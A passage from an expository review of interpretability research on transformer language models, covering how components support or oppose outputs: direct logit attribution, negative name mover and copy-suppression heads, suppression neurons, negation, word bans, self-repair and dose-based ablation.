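A model with a higher net count doesn't necessarily have a larger sufficient set. Mistral has the highest net count and one of the smallest sufficient sets, while OPT has the lowest net count and the largest sufficient set. The searches for sufficient sets were also less complete for the largest models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the search succeeded on only 32 of 60 predictions.

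All these counts depend on what is treated as one component. If Oskin treats each attention head as a single component instead of 64 channels, the net count for the main model falls from 53 to 24. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found an even larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B. For choosing between singular and plural verbs, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the individual dimensions of the feed-forward layers' outputs. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely when all other neurons were set to their average activations. This supports Oskin's finding that small sets can be enough, although the 200 neurons cover a whole task instead of a single prediction.

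### Is the opposition a rival circuit?

Oskin regards the opposing contributions as overhead from moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organized. They could instead form a competing circuit, a specific set of components that suppresses a token. Leaving them out would then omit much of the explanation.

To test this, Oskin collected 100 pairs of positions per model that shared their last four tokens but where the model confidently predicted different next tokens. Each position's predicted token was therefore not the one predicted at the other position. If a competing circuit had suppressed it there, the opposition to it should be unusually strong or concentrated in unusually few components.

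Oskin found that the losing token's negative contributions were not unusually large relative to its positive ones, and were no more concentrated in a few components than chance would produce. In the main model, the negative contributions added up to 0.96 times the positive ones, compared with 0.97 for another plausible candidate and 1.02 for a random word. 26% of the model's components were needed to reach 90% of the negative total, the same share as when Oskin shuffled the signs at random. Five other models gave similar results. Oskin also looked for components that suppress one particular token and found none.

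Much of the opposition doesn't depend on the text. In the main model, about three quarters of the total size of both the positive and the negative contributions came from each component's average output across positions, which fits the overhead explanation. The share was only about a quarter in Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, but the comparison gave the same result after Oskin subtracted the averages.

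The check is good evidence against a broad rival circuit in ordinary text. It could still miss a small group of heads that matters for a particular task, because it compares medians over many predictions. In their labeling task, Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that write against the most recent label. Disabling them nearly tripled the right label's lead over the wrong one.

### A contribution that later heads erase

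Direct logit attribution treats whatever a component writes as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is false. They studied GELU-4L, a small model with four layers, and measured how much of a head's output b was still present in the stream a:

projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

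A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that none of it is left. For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads had written to the stream. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together erased about 91% of the first-layer head's output. This is the kind of clean-up Elhage and colleagues had suspected.

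The erasing heads respond to what the first head writes. When Janiak and colleagues kept the first head's output from reaching the part of the erasing heads that determines what they copy, the ratio after the third layer's attention stayed at 0.91.

Direct logit attribution assigns a positive contribution to the writing head and negative contributions to the erasing heads, even when most of the two effects cancel before the output. Janiak and colleagues compared these contributions on 30 texts, using the logit difference between the model's top two tokens as the target. They found a correlation of −0.70 between the writing head's contribution and that of the erasing heads, which removed on average about 61% of the writing head's apparent contribution.

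Janiak and colleagues then built prompts where the writing head's credit was misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top", and the writing head appears to support this choice. They replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and its contribution stayed about the same, so it can't have come from the mention of a cupboard or the word "top". For other heads with high contributions, the same replacement made a large difference.

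This experiment shows that the writing head's support for "bottom" doesn't depend on the prompt. The head may still affect the output, since a constant contribution can change a logit and the erasure is incomplete. The case involves only one head in a small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers and combining direct logit attribution with activation patching, which includes a component's effects through later components.

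A net total doesn't solve the problem, because a count based on it can single out the positive contributor whose removal would change the total least. Suppose a writing head contributes +3, six erasing heads contribute −0.45 each, and three other components contribute +1 each. The net is 3.3, and the writing head alone supplies more than 90% of it, so the net count is one. But if the writing head were removed, the erasing heads would have nothing to erase, and the total would fall only from 3.3 to 3. Removing any one of the other three positive contributors would lower the total by 1.

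Such erasure is probably less common among the components in Oskin's counts, because most of them are in late layers, with few later components to erase their output. In the eleven outside models where Oskin checked, 55–93% of the counted components were in the last quarter of the layers. Late components can still get too much credit, because they pass on what earlier ones computed. In the main model, the later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the top 16 from the earlier half.

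Oskin recovered the earlier components by tracing the inputs of the 53 direct contributors, then the inputs of those inputs, until no new components appeared. This raised the median from 53 to 736 components, or 1.6% of the model. Removing all of them changed 98% of predictions, compared with 9% for random sets of the same size.

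## Components that push against an output

Negative contributions are common in Oskin's counts, but that doesn't show that any component mainly lowers a score. The best evidence that some do comes from two attention heads in GPT-2 small. Removing them makes the model favor the right answer more strongly on one well-studied task.

### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The target score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 template-generated sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

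The researchers traced the behavior to 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To find the heads that act on the output directly, Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names.
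2. Run the original prompt again, but swap in one head's output from the second version and hold every other head at its original value.
3. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Patching any of the three name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) lowered the difference. The labels give the layer and the head, counting from zero. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised the difference, so these two heads normally push the output away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers.

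Name mover heads and negative name mover heads have nearly opposite effects. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most promoted tokens in over 95% of cases. When the researchers flipped the sign of the negative name movers' output, the same was true in 98% of cases. Both kinds of head attend to the names in the prompt, so their opposite effects can't be seen from attention weights or norms.

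Wang and colleagues also tested the 26 heads as a circuit by setting all other heads to their average outputs on prompts with unrelated names. The table shows the logit difference after they removed some of the 26 in the same way.

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| L9H9 | 2.26 |
| L9H9 and L10H0 | 1.91 |
| All three name movers | 2.11 |
| L10H7 (negative) | 3.27 |
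| L11H10 (negative) | 3.13 |
| Both negative name movers | 4.07 |

The circuit without its two negative heads favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. The first row is uncertain because the paper's main text implies 3.10 for the complete circuit, but the negative heads' effects don't depend on that row. Removing L10H7 after L11H10 adds 0.94, and removing L11H10 after L10H7 adds 0.80. The small rise after removing the third name mover is harder to explain, and probably reflects changes in the remaining heads' outputs.

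To check that every head in the circuit matters, Wang and colleagues measured the absolute change from removing it, usually after removing some related heads first. As a share of the full model's 3.56, this change is 26% for L10H7 and 22% for L11H10, compared with 10% for L9H9, 10% for L10H0 and 6% for L9H6. The scores show that all five heads affect the output, but reading them as a ranking of support would put L10H7 and L11H10 first, even though both push against the output.

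Leaving out the components that push against an output can also make a circuit look better. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the negative name movers and without the backup heads, which copy the name when the name movers are missing. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit did worse when they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Matching the model's score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the components the model uses, as Heimersheim and Nanda warned.

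### Copy suppression

It seems odd for a model to learn heads that work against right answers. Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge the model's bets, since a confident mistake is costly in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked for an explanation outside the task by studying L10H7 on ordinary web text. They found that it mainly suppresses tokens that the model is about to repeat. For the prompt "All's fair in love and", this works in three steps:

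1. **Copying:** Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which has already appeared.
2. **Attention:** L10H7 detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends to the earlier "love".
3. **Suppression:** It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

L10H7's attribution score depends on the target, and a head that only lowers logits can support the right answer. Suppose that the right answer is "war", that earlier layers give "love" a logit of 3 and "war" a logit of 2, and that no other word is plausible. "War" then has a probability of 27%. If L10H7 lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the probability of "war" rises to 73%. The head contributes −2 to the logit of "love", 0 to the logit of "war" and +2 to the logit of "war" minus the logit of "love".

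In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which appeared earlier in the text, so L10H7 suppresses it by the same mechanism. The head looks harmful because copying gives the right answer in every example of the task.

McDougall and colleagues tested the last two steps using the model's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They then calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. In 95.7% of cases, it was the predicted token. The match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with the token's input representation, so the head responds to what the model is predicting, not just to repeated words.

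To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything from L10H7 except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the edited model with one in which they had replaced the head's whole direct effect by its average:

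share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's effect removed)

Both divergences are average KL divergences from the intact model's predictions. The share was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

This is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role. The KL divergence has no sign, but the direction is known because the edit keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers a logit. That direction doesn't show whether the head helps the model, but McDougall and colleagues found that removing the head makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text on average. They sampled from the 5% of cases where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit, and 80% of the sample fit the three steps.

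L10H7 also affects calibration, or how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate probability on fewer tokens and make the model more overconfident, while L10H7 does the opposite more than any other head. (McDougall and colleagues also report that removing L10H7 makes the model underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with this result.) They caution that better calibration may be a side effect. The head may have developed to correct naive copying by earlier layers, which would improve calibration by removing wrong guesses.

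Similar heads exist in other models, but the evidence is thinner. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that best fit the attention pattern were among the three that most opposed the right name in the indirect-object task. The Pythia models, a family of open research models, show a weaker form. Other parts of the circuit also vary between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models with about a billion active parameters on the indirect-object task. In Pythia 1B, the heads that mattered most attend to the previous token. In OLMo 1B, they steer attention away from the repeated name, and in OLMoE, they are name movers. Researchers therefore have to look for suppressing heads in each model separately.

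### Suppression neurons

Feed-forward layers also contain suppressing components. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looks for neurons that behave alike across separately trained models. In later layers, almost all of these neurons fall into three groups. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens and have little effect on most others. Suppression neurons lower the probability of such a set. Partition neurons raise the probability of one part of the vocabulary and lower that of the rest.

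The paper finds these neurons without running the model on any text. It compares a neuron's output vector with every token's output direction, which gives one number per vocabulary token. The distribution of these numbers has high kurtosis for both prediction and suppression neurons, which means that they affect a few tokens far more than the rest. The skew is positive for prediction neurons, whose extreme values are positive, and negative for suppression neurons, whose extreme values are negative.

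For example, in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a neuron that lowers three tokens by the same amount without affecting the others has a kurtosis of 331 and a skew of −18. A neuron that raises the same three tokens instead has the same kurtosis but a skew of +18. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each deviation, so it loses the sign, just as a norm does. It can be used to find neurons that act on a few specific tokens, but not to determine whether they promote or suppress those tokens.

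The sign of a neuron's output weights doesn't always show whether it promotes or suppresses a token, because the neuron writes its output vector multiplied by its activation. In GPT-2, activations barely go below zero, so a neuron whose vector lowers certain tokens' logits will lower them whenever it is strongly active. Many newer models use gated feed-forward layers, where activations can be strongly negative. In such models, Oskin found that nearly half the components carrying a prediction had negative activations. When its activation is negative, a neuron promotes the tokens that its weights suggest it suppresses. Direct logit attribution avoids this mistake because it includes the activation.

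Components can also suppress other internal features instead of tokens. For example, a feature for a familiar name can inhibit a model's default refusal to answer.

### How models process "not"

Given the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and then demote amphibians, or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a representation that directly promotes other animals, such as mammals. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call these mechanisms suppression and construction, and found both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

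Researchers projected the output of each attention layer from 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary and had another language model judge the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens. In over 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted a token related to an alternative to the negated concept, such as "solid" for "not gas". In over 30%, at least one layer suppressed a token related to the negated concept itself, such as "Europeans" for "not Europe". Both effects were most common at layer 14.

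These figures support the view that construction is more common, but they probably overstate the gap. Far more words fit "not in Europe" than "in Europe", so a promoted token is more likely to count as a match by chance. The figures also count examples, not logits, so they don't show which mechanism has the larger effect on the answer. Other evidence from the feed-forward layers also favors construction. Zhou and colleagues inspected features in these layers and found some that promoted fitting words, such as "Windows" after a request for operating systems that aren't open source. The tokens these features suppressed mostly made no sense as a group.

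A single signed score can't distinguish construction, which raises one word's logit, from suppression, which lowers another's. If the target is the logit of "mammal" minus the logit of "frog", a component that raises "mammal" by 2 and one that lowers "frog" by 2 both score +2. The logit difference is still a good measure of whether the model handles the negation, but telling construction from suppression requires the effect on each word's logit separately. Keeping the component's whole output vector lets us calculate both the difference and the separate effects.

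Zhou and colleagues also found that later attention layers work against the correct answer. Across six models, accuracy was 92–97% on prompts without negation and 45–58% on the same prompts with it. Yet adding the negation moved the balance between the two answers in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. To stop attention in the later layers from bringing in information, they let each token attend only to itself and the first token. With the best choice of starting layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B.

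Zhou and colleagues describe these late heads as shortcuts that promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Such a head can get a negative score for the correct answer's lead by raising a competing word's logit, without lowering the correct answer's. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduces accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 improves accuracy. A measure of only the size of the accuracy change would mark both groups of layers as important without showing that only one of them helps.

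### Why "do not use the word X" fails

Telling a model not to use a word gives it a particular word to suppress. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. The model used the banned word in 5% of samples when its probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

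Rana used direct logit attribution to compare prompts where the model's most likely answer obeyed the ban with prompts where it didn't. The table shows the average contributions to the forbidden word's logit in the last layer, for prompts where the word had a probability of at least 80% without the ban.

| Outcome | Feed-forward layer | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban obeyed | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 |
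| Ban violated | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 |

In both groups, attention pushes the word down and the feed-forward sublayer pushes it up. The two groups' sums differ by 3.17 logits, with 2.77 coming from the feed-forward sublayer and 0.40 from attention. The groups had nearly identical contributions without the ban, so the difference comes from how the model responds to the instruction. When the ban works, most of the reduction in this layer therefore comes from the feed-forward sublayer pushing less toward the word rather than attention pushing harder against it.

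This kind of suppression doesn't produce a negative score. The feed-forward layer supports the forbidden word in every case, and only comparing runs shows that the instruction has weakened that support. The +9.66 is also hard to interpret by itself. Rana's formula doesn't subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, so part of the number may be an increase that all tokens share.

Attention weights would not have shown the difference between failures and successes. The model gave the forbidden word 1.1% of its attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not show that naming the word caused the failures.

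Rana then took the residual stream at the last position from a run without the ban and inserted it into a run with the ban, one layer at a time. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, so the suppression was present in the late stream. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, because the ban had sometimes made the word more likely. This happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Averaging the absolute changes would have combined these opposite effects into one large number.

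The patching experiment is good evidence that the late layers carry the instruction's effect. It is weaker evidence that attention does the suppressing, since replacing any single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. The comparison between outcomes is also biased, as Rana notes. A prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word is still the likely answer, so failures are bound to show less suppression.

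### Ranking supporters and opponents separately

If opponents matter, a method for controlling a model should look for them too. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, present such a method, called NeuronLLM. It finds the neurons that help and hurt a model on multiple-choice questions:

1. Write three versions of each question with the options in different orders.
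2. Score every feed-forward neuron by integrated gradients, with an activation of zero as the reference and the probability of the correct option among the four as the target.
3. Add up the scores over the three versions, so that neurons behind a lucky guess get less credit.
4. List the highest-scoring neurons for each question as "good" and the lowest-scoring ones as "bad". Drop any neuron that is good for one question and bad for another.
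5. Add up the remaining scores over all the questions and keep the top and bottom neurons.

Restricting the probability to the four options serves the same purpose as a logit difference. A neuron that raises all four options equally gets a score of zero, even though it might raise the correct option's probability over the whole vocabulary.

To improve the model's performance, Li and colleagues double the activations of the good neurons and set those of the bad neurons to zero. To make it worse, they do the reverse. Suppose one neuron adds 0.1 to the correct option's probability, another subtracts 0.1, and their effects are additive. A ranking by absolute value would give them the same rank. Doubling both or zeroing both would leave the probability unchanged, but doubling the first and zeroing the second would raise it by 0.2.

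NeuronLLM outperformed earlier neuron-finding methods on four tasks, ranging from name recognition to commonsense reasoning, in two sizes of Llama 2 and in Baichuan 2-7B. These gains support ranking the two groups separately. But when an edit changes both groups at once, its success doesn't show how much the opposing neurons contributed.

A bad neuron in this sense may also do something useful that happens to interfere with one kind of question, as L10H7 does in the indirect-object task. Step 4 removes neurons whose sign changes within a task, but Li and colleagues identify neurons from only five examples per task, so a neuron that opposes the answer in all five could still support it in other examples.

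### Does Oskin's result conflict with copy suppression?

Oskin searched for rival circuits in pairs of positions with the same last four tokens but different confident predictions, and found no components dedicated to keeping a particular token from winning. The contributions to the losing token's logit had a positive total in at least 95% of pairs. It lost because the winning token's total was higher, by a median of three to five logits.

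Removing components gave similar results. Removing eight of the components that most supported the winning token changed the prediction in 30–72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token made that token win in 8–26% of pairs. According to Oskin, the same removal would help any other token as much, so even these wins aren't a sign of targeted suppression.

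One of the six models was GPT-2 small, which contains L10H7, but the results are mostly compatible because Oskin was looking for a dedicated circuit, which would oppose one particular token. L10H7 suppresses whichever token the model is about to copy, and it can do this for most of the vocabulary. Oskin compared the losing token with another candidate from the model's top fifty. If L10H7 suppressed both tokens, they would look alike in that comparison.

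Copy suppression requires a token that has already appeared in the text and that earlier layers predict. Oskin's pairs don't have to meet either condition, and a median over 100 pairs can hide an effect that occurs in a minority of them.

A single head is even harder to see because Oskin counts its 64 channels separately. In GPT-2 small, removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token raised its logit by 1.6, or about 0.2 per component. If a head lowered a token's logit by 2, spread evenly over its channels, each channel would contribute only −0.03, and none would be among the top eight. The head would also make up just 0.14% of the 46,080 components, too little to change a count of how widely the opposition is spread.

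The two papers disagree about why some components push against an output. Oskin attributes this to overhead, but that can't fully explain L10H7, because the head's target depends on the model's current prediction and removing the head makes the model worse at predicting text. Still, one head is little evidence about the thousands of other components with negative contributions, and for those Oskin's evidence is stronger.

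The negation and word-ban studies also fit Oskin's account of how tokens usually lose. Zhou and colleagues found that models promote the alternative more often than they suppress the negated concept. In the last layer of the model Rana studied, weaker support mattered more than stronger opposition. Some components do suppress tokens, but a token can also lose without being suppressed.

Repeating Oskin's comparison on a more selective set of cases would settle much of the remaining uncertainty. In these cases, the losing token would appear earlier in the text and be a leading prediction before layer 10, while the comparison token would be equally likely but new to the text. Each head would count as a single component. If copy suppression matters in ordinary competition between tokens, L10H7 and L11H10 should lower the losing token's logit much more than the comparison token's.

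## Self-repair: why removing an important component can change little

An ablation score combines a component's own effect with how later components respond to its removal. Because of self-repair, the score can be close to zero even for a component that supplied most of the output.

### What an ablation score combines

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the recovery by subtraction:

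self-repair = direct contribution lost − drop in the target score

If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has recovered 0.3, so self-repair is 0.3. The signs flip for an opposing head: if it contributes −0.5 and its removal raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3. Self-repair is also −0.3 if a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by 0.8, because later components depended on its output. A self-repair value is therefore ambiguous without the sign of the direct contribution.

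McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe two simple ways in which a removal can have no effect. Suppose an early component writes 3 toward a token:

| Case | Later component, intact | Later component, after removal | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Backup | 0 | +3 | 3 and 3 |

The early component's ablation score is 0 in both cases. That score is reasonable for erasure, because none of the component's contribution of 3 reached the output, but in the backup case the component supplied the entire output. Signed contributions in the intact model distinguish the two cases, because the later component scores −3 in the erasure case and 0 in the backup case. However, that 0 doesn't show that the later component would take over if the early one were removed.

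### Backup name movers

The first known example came from the indirect-object task, where removing all three name movers from the circuit lowered the logit difference by only about a fifth. The backup heads took over some of the copying, and the negative name movers lowered the correct name's logit less.

Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, although the term "backup" suggests that they are idle until something breaks. When given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names in the indirect-object task too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers normally remove this signal once they have acted. The experiment only weakly supports this idea, because the earlier residual stream also lacks everything else the intervening layers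 would have added.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair, because this training method randomly disables parts of a network and could train the network to compensate for missing components. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

### The Hydra effect

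That model had 7 billion parameters and belonged to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. McGrath and colleagues tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks for the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the contribution, though one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

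In examples from McGrath and colleagues, replacing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more to the top token, while the remaining attention layers barely changed. The researchers call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace lost ones. Some feed-forward layers that lowered the top token's logit in the intact model lowered it less after the replacement.

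For attention layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributed 2 logits would have an ablation score of about 0.6. The later recovery was also close to proportional to the layer's contribution. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance across prompts.

Almost all of the recovery at layer 23 came from feed-forward layers erasing less, while attention played a larger part after removals in earlier layers. The source of the recovery affects which score to trust. If later layers were already erasing part of a contribution, the direct contribution overstates how much of it reached the output. The ablation score understates what the removed layer did in the intact model when another attention layer takes over.

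### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads. They used a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text, for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and smaller samples for others. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most directly. Models of several families and sizes partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers.

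The amount of recovery varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had raised the logit raised it further. For some heads with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head.

Part of the recovery comes from the final normalization, whose divisor S grows with the length of the residual stream. A head that supports the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream and reduce the divisor to S′. If nothing else changes, then

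change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the original logit is 12, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, a recovery of 0.23. The size of the recovery depends on the target score. If the target is instead a lead of 4 logits over a rival, and the head contributes 0.5 to this lead, the lead falls by 0.43 at the same ratio, a recovery of only 0.07.

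When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, the normalization divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head's contribution was high. It shrank on 99% of these tokens when they used the head's average output instead, and on all of them when they used zeros. They estimate that normalization recovers around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. This figure is probably too high, because they capped the share recovered on each token between 0 and 100%, so tokens where normalization made the loss worse count as zero instead of negative. They treat the number as a rough indication.

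### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also traced the recovery to individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Like the erasing heads that Janiak and colleagues found, some of these neurons partly cancel a head's output, and they cancel less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

One experiment on Pythia-160M removed a head just before the last feed-forward layer and examined the tokens where this layer compensated most for the removal. The neuron that compensated most usually contributed negatively in the intact model and less negatively after the removal. The layer as a whole almost always contributed positively. A single signed score for the layer would therefore have kept the layer's sign but hidden the opposing neuron.

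A few neurons can account for much of the recovery. When one head in Llama-7B was removed, the neuron that recovered most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons that recover most differ across tokens. In the Pythia example, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Picking the largest responses after each removal exaggerates how concentrated the recovery is, because many other neurons change slightly and partly cancel out. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons change in this way.

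### How much signed contributions overpredict

Self-repair also limits what signed contributions can predict. If nothing responded to a removal, the target logit would fall by the sum of the removed contributions. Oskin compared this prediction with the actual fall in the main model from the component counts:

| Top contributors removed | Actual fall as a share of the predicted fall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
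| 16 | 50% |
| 64 | 47% |

If the top 16 components contribute 10 logits in total, removing them lowers the logit by about 5, so about half of their contribution is recovered. This share hardly depends on how many components Oskin removed, which suggests that the recovery grows roughly in proportion to the contribution removed.

Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, but normalization probably also contributes, because removing a component shortens the stream and normalization then scales up the remaining logits. In the released GPT-2, this problem was so severe that the actual effect had the opposite sign from the predicted one. Oskin therefore prefers to measure damage by the target's lead over its strongest competitor. The choice mattered less in the main model, where the logit and the lead typically changed in opposite directions in only 3% of cases.

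### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares two states of a model, so it can't show whether a later component switches on after the damage or was responding in proportion all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead changed the signal in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues gave models factual statements and asked whether each was true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. The target score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each of four models, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that strongly supported the right answer for both true and false statements.

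They then set the core to a chosen dose:

activation = midpoint + dose × (actual activation − partner's activation) / 2

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation at 5, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of 3, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value of 1. Doses below −1 lower it past the partner's value.

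Ordinary ablations also apply a dose, but researchers don't choose it. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −1.5 for the true statement and +1.5 for the false one, so it pushes the model toward "false" in both cases. Replacing the neuron's value with its value on a random statement gives a dose near +1 if that statement has the same truth value as the original, and near −1 if it has the opposite one. This could explain some of the noise in earlier studies, since the same method sometimes changes almost nothing and sometimes reverses the signal.

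To measure another component's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the same dose. The contribution E is the resulting drop in the target score. Between −1 and +1, it follows roughly a straight line:

E(dose) = own + gain × dose

The first term, own, is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about truth. The gain measures how the contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive gain a relay, because it passes on the core's signal. They call one with a negative gain a counterweight; its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

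### Results in four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that come after the core. Most were neurons, and the rest were attention channels or fixed combinations of channels or neurons. The second column of the table gives the drop in the target score when the core goes from +1 to −1.

| Model | Drop from inverting the core | Components tested | Counterweights | Relays | No clear gain |
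|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.9% | 22 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.6% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | – | 81 | 52 | 16 | 13 |

The core accounts for just over a quarter of the effect, not more than half as Ahmad and colleagues conclude. Inverting the core removes its push toward the right answer and adds a push toward the wrong one. Its share should therefore be measured against a 200% drop in the score, which is what exchanging every activation with the partner's would produce by fully reversing the model's preference. With the core inverted, all four models still favored the right answer on average, which is consistent with the smaller share.

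The 68 components that "follow the law" are those whose gain differs reliably from zero, which doesn't show that their response is a straight line. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted the same points much better. The response is therefore smooth and roughly proportional, with no sign of an abrupt switch, but not exactly linear.

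The researchers chose components whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words about truth or falsity, such as "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays doesn't describe the models as a whole.

### From opposition to support

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma is an example of a counterweight that changes sign. The table gives its contribution to the correct verdict, summed over true and false statements, next to the value on the fitted line.

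| Dose | Measured contribution | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| −1 (inverted) | +1.09 | +1.02 |
| −3 | +3.26 | +3.93 |
| −5 | +3.77 | +6.84 |
| −7 | +3.94 | +9.75 |

The neuron opposes whichever answer the core favors. In the intact model, that is the right answer. Inverting the core makes it favor the wrong answer, so the neuron's opposition then supports the right one, without the neuron needing to detect any damage.

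The line crosses zero at a dose of about −0.3. At a dose of 0 it gives −0.44, so removing the core's signal would raise the neuron's contribution by about 1.5 logits, but the contribution would still be negative. An ablation study would record this increase as recovery. Ordinary ablations give the core the same value on true and false statements, which can remove its information about truth but can't invert it, so they can't produce the full reversal.

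The highest value, +3.9, occurs only at a dose of −7, far outside the range of natural activations. At that dose, the line predicts more than twice the measured contribution, so the law no longer holds. Within the range where the law was tested, the neuron reaches only +1.09.

Inverting the core moves the neuron's contribution by 3.2 logits in favor of the right answer. A magnitude-only score would instead fall from 2.14 to 1.09, making the neuron look less important.

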